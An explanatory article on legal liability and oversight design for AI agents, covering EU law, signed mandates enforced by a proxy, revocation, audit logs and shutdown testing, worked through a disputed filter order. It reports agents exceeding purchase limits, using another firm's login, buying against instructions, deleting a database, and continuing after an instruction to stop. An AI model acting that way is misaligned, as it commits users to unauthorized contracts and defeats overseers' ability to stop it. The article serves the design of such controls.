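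The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes, and companies can't claim under it. If the filter company and PocketOS were in Germany, neither could use the directive against its provider. A consumer whose agent spent $900 instead of $200 couldn't either, because she has lost only money. But if she told an agent to tidy her laptop and it permanently deleted ten years of family photographs, she could claim compensation from the company that made the agent.

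She would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning not as safe as people are entitled to expect. An agent that deletes files after its user has told it to ask first seems a strong candidate. Proving a fault inside an AI model is difficult, so the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

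The directive normally lets a manufacturer defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, that was within its control. Most providers can change their agents remotely at any time, so they will seldom be able to say that the product was no longer under their control.

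A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Writing a prompt probably isn't a substantial modification, but retraining the model or removing its confirmation step could be. If the deployer and the provider both contributed to the damage, the consumer can recover the full amount from the provider, which must then pursue the deployer for its share. The consumer's own carelessness can reduce her claim, and she may recover little or nothing if she pressed "yes" without reading the agent's prompt, "Permanently delete 40,000 photos?"

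## How should approval, logging and shutdown be designed?

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have a way for people to stop them. No general US rule requires this, so most deployers must decide for themselves what an approval screen should show, what to log and how to shut an agent down. The legal questions in the filter dispute can guide these decisions, because the answer to each depends on something a system can record or do.

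### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

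The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

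In US tort law, the power to stop something doesn't by itself create a duty to use it. Article 26 creates that duty for the deployers it covers. It also requires them to monitor, so they would find it awkward to argue, as the defendants did in *Combs v. Scott*, that nobody was obliged to look.

Neither article applies yet. An amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. The rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The deployer's duties follow the same dates (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards, most of which were still unfinished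 in October (the European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2025).

An agent that buys filters probably won't be high-risk even then, while one that rejects job applicants probably will. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability but leaves the architecture of the controls open.

The six-month minimum for logs is too short for commercial disputes. A US supplier normally has four years to sue over a sale of goods, and an indemnity claim may arise long after delivery. A company that deletes its logs after six months could lose the only evidence of what its agent agreed to.

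### Turning the legal questions into features

| Legal question | System feature | In the filter order |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company know the material facts? | A notice that lists every departure from the mandate | "800 units, limit 500. Indemnity clause not in approved terms. Login not issued to this agent." |
| What did the company agree to? | Separate buttons for keeping the output and approving the act | The manager can ask to keep the filters without approving the login |
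| Did it reject the order in time? | A holding period that freezes the goods and the payment | The boxes stay sealed and the invoice unpaid until Thursday |
| Did suppliers know the agent's authority had ended? | Revocation that also notifies counterparties | Every supplier gets a message, and the system reports any that failed |
| Did anyone with a duty to stop the agent do so? | A named person and a tested halt time | The manager on call can stop all orders within one minute |

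The notice should come from a program that compares the log with the mandate, not from the agent, whose summary may be wrong. The log needs enough detail for this comparison. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, recommends separate entries for the user's instructions, the system's inferences, the merchant's offer and terms, and whatever the agent accepted. Patel would also save a timestamped copy of the terms in force when the order went through, because a supplier's website may show different terms a month later.

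No program can check everything, so the notice should also list what the program did not check, for example "supplier's terms not compared". This has a legal drawback, because a manager who sees that line and clicks "approve" has knowingly gone ahead without all the facts. Showing the line is still better, because she can then spend five minutes reading the terms.

Labelling the two buttons isn't enough, because the company can't keep the filters under a contract and drop the clause it dislikes. The "keep" button should therefore send the supplier an offer to buy the filters on stated terms, and the company should leave the goods in their boxes until the supplier agrees. The separate button can do more about the login, because the login isn't part of the sale. The company can keep the filters, record that it doesn't approve the access, and tell the distributor.

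A holding period in the company's own software doesn't bind the supplier, and the time for rejecting goods keeps running during it. The company can ask suppliers to agree in advance to, say, three business days for reviewing automated orders. Without such an agreement, the system should at least tell the supplier on the first day that the order is under review and when to expect an answer. It should also remind the manager before the holding period ends, because a failure to respond could look like approval.

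The person assigned to shut down the agent needs to be reachable at any hour and have the password. The company should test the shutdown regularly, including once on a weekend, and measure the time from the alert to the agent's last action. At Knight Capital, people saw the problem but had no procedure for halting the router. How quickly the shutdown needs to work depends on how fast the agent can do damage. In Hoffman's weekend example, orders went out every 14 seconds, so a shutdown that took five minutes would let through about 21 more.

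### Signed mandates and a checkpoint

A limit typed into a prompt works only if the model follows it. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes moving the limit into a file that the principal digitally signs and a separate program enforces. The file names the principal and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and states when the permission expires. Each permission, or grant, covers one tool, such as the function that places orders. It can restrict the values the agent enters and set a quota on the total.

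The enforcing program is a proxy, which sits between the agent and its tools. It is designed for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the agent tries to use a tool, the proxy checks the signature, the dates, the values and the quota, then makes one of three decisions:

- It permits the call if a grant covers it and is marked "auto".
- It escalates the call to a person if a grant covers it and is marked "confirm".
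- It denies everything else, including anything the file doesn't mention.

No language model takes part in the decision, so nobody can talk the proxy into an exception.

Under a grant for up to 500 filters at up to $20 each, the proxy would deny the order for 800. It wouldn't refer the order to the manager, because escalation also requires a grant that covers the order. A company that wants larger orders referred for approval needs a second grant, perhaps for 501 to 1,000 filters, marked "confirm". A $10,000 quota would prevent the agent from getting around the unit limit by splitting the order into two orders of 400, because at $20 each the second would bring the total to $16,000.

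The proxy would catch the other two departures less reliably. Its rules can compare numbers and match values against a list, but they can't interpret a paragraph of legal text. It would catch the indemnity only if the ordering tool had a field for the version of the supplier's terms and the grant accepted only approved versions. As for the login, Racioppi's design stops the agent from going around the proxy by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. But a supplier's public website accepts anyone with a password, so the company would also have to block the agent's other routes to the internet.

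The proxy records every decision in a log designed to reveal edits. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. An outside service timestamps the chain at intervals, which would help the company persuade a supplier or a court that it didn't rewrite the record after the dispute began. An operator could still tamper with entries made since the last timestamp.

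Racioppi also provides for ratification. A principal can later approve an action that the proxy denied or escalated, and the system adds a signed record of the approval without changing the original entry. Keeping both records is right because a court needs to see that the act lacked authority and when the company approved it. But a call that the proxy denied never reached the supplier, so there is no act to ratify, and approving it later only authorizes a new attempt. The approval record would be most useful for acts that got past the proxy, such as accepting the indemnity, because there is then an act to ratify. The record should include the notice the manager saw.

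### Revocation when a call is already under way

Canceling an agent's access stops its next call but not necessarily one that is already running. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agents' permissions, and their checklist for deployers includes the question of whether revoking a task stops calls that are pending or in flight. They sketch a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but revokes the task after 45 minutes. The system must allow queries made before the revocation, deny a query at minute 50 even if the agent has saved its old credentials, and have a rule for any query that was running at minute 45.

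The usual safeguard is an access token that expires after a set time. Surapani and colleagues object that a token can still be valid after the task is finished or the user has changed their mind. They rate two common arrangements, a tool server with standard web authorization and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, as substantially meeting their timing requirement. Both use short-lived credentials, though neither links them to the task's progress. In a third, illustrative arrangement, where one company's agent delegates to another company's, they found revoking access at one company doesn't revoke it at the other.

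For a purchase, what can still be stopped depends on how far the order has got:

- If it is waiting in the company's own queue, the system can delete it.
- If it has gone out but the supplier hasn't accepted it, the system can send a withdrawal, which is normally effective if it arrives before the acceptance.
- If the supplier has accepted it, the company can only ask for a cancellation, and contract law decides whether it has to pay.
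- If the truck has left, the company can prepare to reject or hold the goods.

For each open order, a good stop button would do whichever of these still applies. Most only end the program, and someone then has to find out what it had already sent.

### Letting the supplier check

A supplier may not have heard that an agent's authority has ended, and the company's own controls don't solve that problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which the supplier's software checks the agent's authority before each transaction.

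The company first registers the agent and the legal documents that define its authority. When the agent places an order, it presents a credential that refers to those documents. The supplier's software checks the credential against a signed registry record and looks for any revocation. If the company later revokes the agent's authority, the company's system notifies the suppliers' systems, which refuse further orders. The revocation also cancels the credentials of any agents that the first agent created. The record shows when the authority legally ended and when the agent stopped, so the parties can measure the delay.

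Credentials also expire, which limits the damage if someone misses a revocation notice. In the earlier example, 20 suppliers missed the revocation email, and a forgotten copy of the agent sent them orders an hour later. If the agent's credentials had lasted 30 minutes and the suppliers had checked them, they would have refused the orders.

This works only with suppliers that have agreed to take part. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the contract between the two companies could treat a recorded revocation as notice, but they accept that legislation would be needed to bind anyone else. Suppliers also have a reason to refuse, because a supplier that reasonably doesn't know about a revocation now gets paid, and checking would remove that protection. Large buyers may be able to insist that suppliers take part, but small ones probably can't.

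*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a rule under which a platform may not turn away an agent just for being automated if the agent meets standards that include revocability and a usable audit trail. Such a rule would give deployers a commercial reason to build these features, because their agents could gain access to websites that currently block them.

A supplier's check could also alert the supplier to limits on the agent's current authority, as well as end old authority. If the credential shows a 500-unit limit, the supplier knows that an order for 800 exceeds it, and the extra 300 shouldn't bind the company. A private limit can't achieve that, however well the company enforces it. But a supplier that can see "up to $20 each" has little reason to quote $18. The credential should therefore return only a yes or no when the supplier submits the proposed quantity and price, and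 limit the number of tries so that the supplier can't find the ceiling by guessing.

### Payment records and the shirt nobody approved

Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies a similar idea to shopping. In the version Google announced in September 2025, the user signs an "intent mandate" describing what the agent may buy, and a "cart mandate" fixes the exact items and price. The user signs the cart mandate if they are there to approve it; otherwise, the agent can complete the purchase under the conditions in the intent mandate. The signed records are meant to show a bank or merchant what the user authorized.

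Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains why ordinary records are not enough. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the AI provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer accepted a valid access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction never left the AI provider's system.

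According to the article, a connected record must tie the user's account, the agent and the task together, state limits specific to the task, and link the records of every company involved. A system must also check each action before it happens, and any later change to the records must be detectable. In the shirt example, the provider would turn the request into limits such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve those limits before the agent started.

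Even a perfect record can prove that an agent's purchase broke the user's instruction without getting the money back. Whether the user, the merchant or the provider bears the loss still depends on card, bank and contract rules. The check before payment is therefore more valuable than evidence afterwards, but it helps only if the merchant or payment service refuses an order that fails it.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill wouldn't expressly require a record that connects the different companies' systems.

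### What is tested and what is in use

None of the three technical proposals has test results yet. Racioppi's system is still under construction. Its targets are for the proxy to add no more than 5% to a typical tool's running time in 95% of automatically decided calls, and for every call to appear in the log even after crashes. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to measure how much their safeguards reduce unlawful acts. Surapani and colleagues describe test scenarios but didn't run them.

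Researchers have tested some related tools. The review by Surapani and colleagues includes AgenTRIM, which limits an agent's permissions at each step. Its developers evaluated it on simulated attacks. Such tests mostly measure whether an attacker can misuse the agent and whether it still finishes its task. They don't show whether a manager could understand a departure notice or reject an order in time. Surapani and colleagues add that studies almost always omit how often a control blocks legitimate actions. This rate matters because a proxy that denied every order would never exceed its mandate, but would leave the plant without filters.

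The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents by academic researchers, found no documented way to stop some agents that can run on their own. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all of a company's agents at once, which people will hesitate to do just to halt one bad order.

AI developers have published more about stopping their own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Publishing the figure lets outsiders compare it with how quickly harm could occur. An agent placing one order every 14 seconds would place two or three more in that time, which most companies could tolerate. But the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. The 35 seconds start at the halt order, so they don't include the time someone takes to notice the problem. Since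 the figure describes OpenAI's internal jobs, a customer can't assume that a purchasing agent built on an OpenAI model would stop as quickly.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Training a model to accept shutdown is worth doing, but it can't replace a stop that works without the model's cooperation. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's email kept going after it received a clear instruction to stop.

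Companies are also starting to handle approvals in office chat. Blycha and colleagues describe a Salesforce integration that lets a team member approve an agent's request for more permissions in Slack. They consider such an approval adequate for low-risk acts inside one company but weak evidence in a dispute with another company, because the message is stored separately from the permission it changed and people can edit or delete it. A company can easily fix much of this problem by copying each approval, with the text the approver saw, into the same log as the agent's actions.

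### Objections to the design

#### People will click "approve" without reading

Most people stop reading prompts that appear constantly, yet Yan's participants mostly chose to be asked. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests also lead users to grant broad permissions to make the prompts stop.

The design reduces the number of prompts by showing the manager only orders that break a limit. Of 12,000 orders in a weekend, perhaps 120 would break one. At two minutes each, she could review those in four hours, instead of the 400 hours needed for all 12,000. If 100 of the 120 contain the same indemnity clause, she could read it once and decide on all 100 together, provided the screen lists the orders she is approving. Blycha and colleagues suggest treating a flood of requests as a warning, to which the system would respond by narrowing what the agent may do or bringing in a second approver.

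This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a manager can get careless with 20 prompts too. Her review also adds little if she relies on the software's judgment. If the software misses 5% of bad orders and she would independently miss 20%, only 1% get past both. If she approves whatever the software marks as safe, the combined miss rate is 5%. One remedy is to include a few known bad orders among the prompts, with the purchase disabled, and see how many she catches. The results would also be better evidence of oversight than a policy document.

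#### Stopping can do damage

Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state" because an abrupt stop can do harm. The safe state depends on the task. For a purchasing agent, it usually means placing no new orders and listing the open ones. For an agent partway through moving a customer database, it may mean finishing the current batch or restoring the old copy.

The stop button should first block new actions that affect anyone outside the company, such as orders, payments and messages, and let internal work reach a planned stopping point. Blycha and colleagues similarly suggest that, where a full stop would cause serious loss, the company should narrow the agent's authority and the parties should agree on notice periods in advance. But if an agent is deleting files, the system should cut off its access at once.

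Somebody has to plan the shutdown in advance, because a person who gets an alert at 3 a.m. can't work out what it will break. In its tests, the company should record how long it takes to block outside actions and how long it takes to reach the safe state. Blocking should take seconds, but reaching the safe state might reasonably take 20 minutes. A court would have trouble calling that delay careless if the company had tested it and had good reasons for it.

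#### Good records help the other side

A company's lawyers may prefer not to have a departure notice, because once the manager has read that the order includes an indemnity, the company can no longer say it didn't know. In *Henderson*, USA Funds' own audits became the main evidence against it. A detailed log is also expensive to protect, because it may contain customer data and trade secrets.

The notice increases the company's exposure if nobody acts on it. An unread warning is worse than none, because it is evidence of what the company could have known and doesn't help the company. A company that isn't willing to assign someone to respond shouldn't let the agent commit it to large contracts.

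Records are more likely to help the company if someone responds to them. An agent's unauthorized order may bind the company even if no one there knew about it, so the company needs to learn of the mistake while it can still cancel. It also needs a log showing that it rejected the order promptly, or that the agent broke a limit set in the provider's own controls. Without that evidence, the company has to rely on the provider's records for its claim against the provider.

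Privacy is easier to handle. Racioppi would store a hash in place of a sensitive value, so the company can later prove what the value was without keeping it readable in the log. A company can also limit who may open the full log and delete it on a schedule, though in the US it must stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

### The filter order under this design

Suppose the company has put its limits in a signed mandate, and the agent can reach the internet only through a proxy that enforces it. On Saturday at 9:00 a.m., the agent tries to open the supplier's portal with the distributor's login. The proxy denies the attempt because the mandate allows only the company's own account. The agent then finds the $20 price through the company's account and tries to order 800 filters. The proxy denies that too, and the manager on call gets a notice.

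If she does nothing, the agent may still order 500. She can also sign a new mandate for 800 if she thinks that is a good buy. The agent would then have ordinary authority in advance, so nobody would later have to ask whether the company ratified the order or what it knew about the quantity.

The agent then orders 500 filters for $10,000, and the supplier's terms include the open-ended indemnity. The ordering tool has no field for terms, so the proxy lets the order through. At 9:05, a program that compares the saved terms with the approved version flags the clause. The manager writes to the supplier that the agent had no authority to accept the clause and asks for written confirmation that the sale goes ahead without it. When the filters arrive on Monday, the warehouse system marks them "do not use" and holds the invoice. If the supplier agrees on Tuesday, the company releases both. If it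 refuses, the company can return the filters unopened and argue that it never approved the clause, since it objected in writing and neither used nor paid for the filters.

Now suppose the company had typed the 500-unit limit into a prompt, so nothing blocked the first order. At 9:00 the agent uses the distributor's login to order 800 units. The notice at 9:02 lists the quantity, the indemnity and the login. The manager stops the agent at 9:03, and the system sends the supplier a withdrawal.

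If the supplier hasn't accepted the order yet, there is no contract. If its software accepted within seconds and the supplier didn't know about the limit, the company is probably bound to buy all 800, just as it was without the design. But with the design, the company finds out before the truck leaves. The supplier may then agree to cancel the extra 300 for a 10% fee of $600, whereas reselling them later at $10 each would lose $3,000.

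That agreement doesn't cover the login. The manager records that the company doesn't approve the access, tells the distributor the same day so it can change its password, and saves the log. The distributor may still have a claim for the access itself, but it would have a much harder time arguing that the company approved the access by keeping the filters. This is especially true if the company also tells the supplier how the agent found the price and offers to pay whatever the supplier would otherwise have charged.
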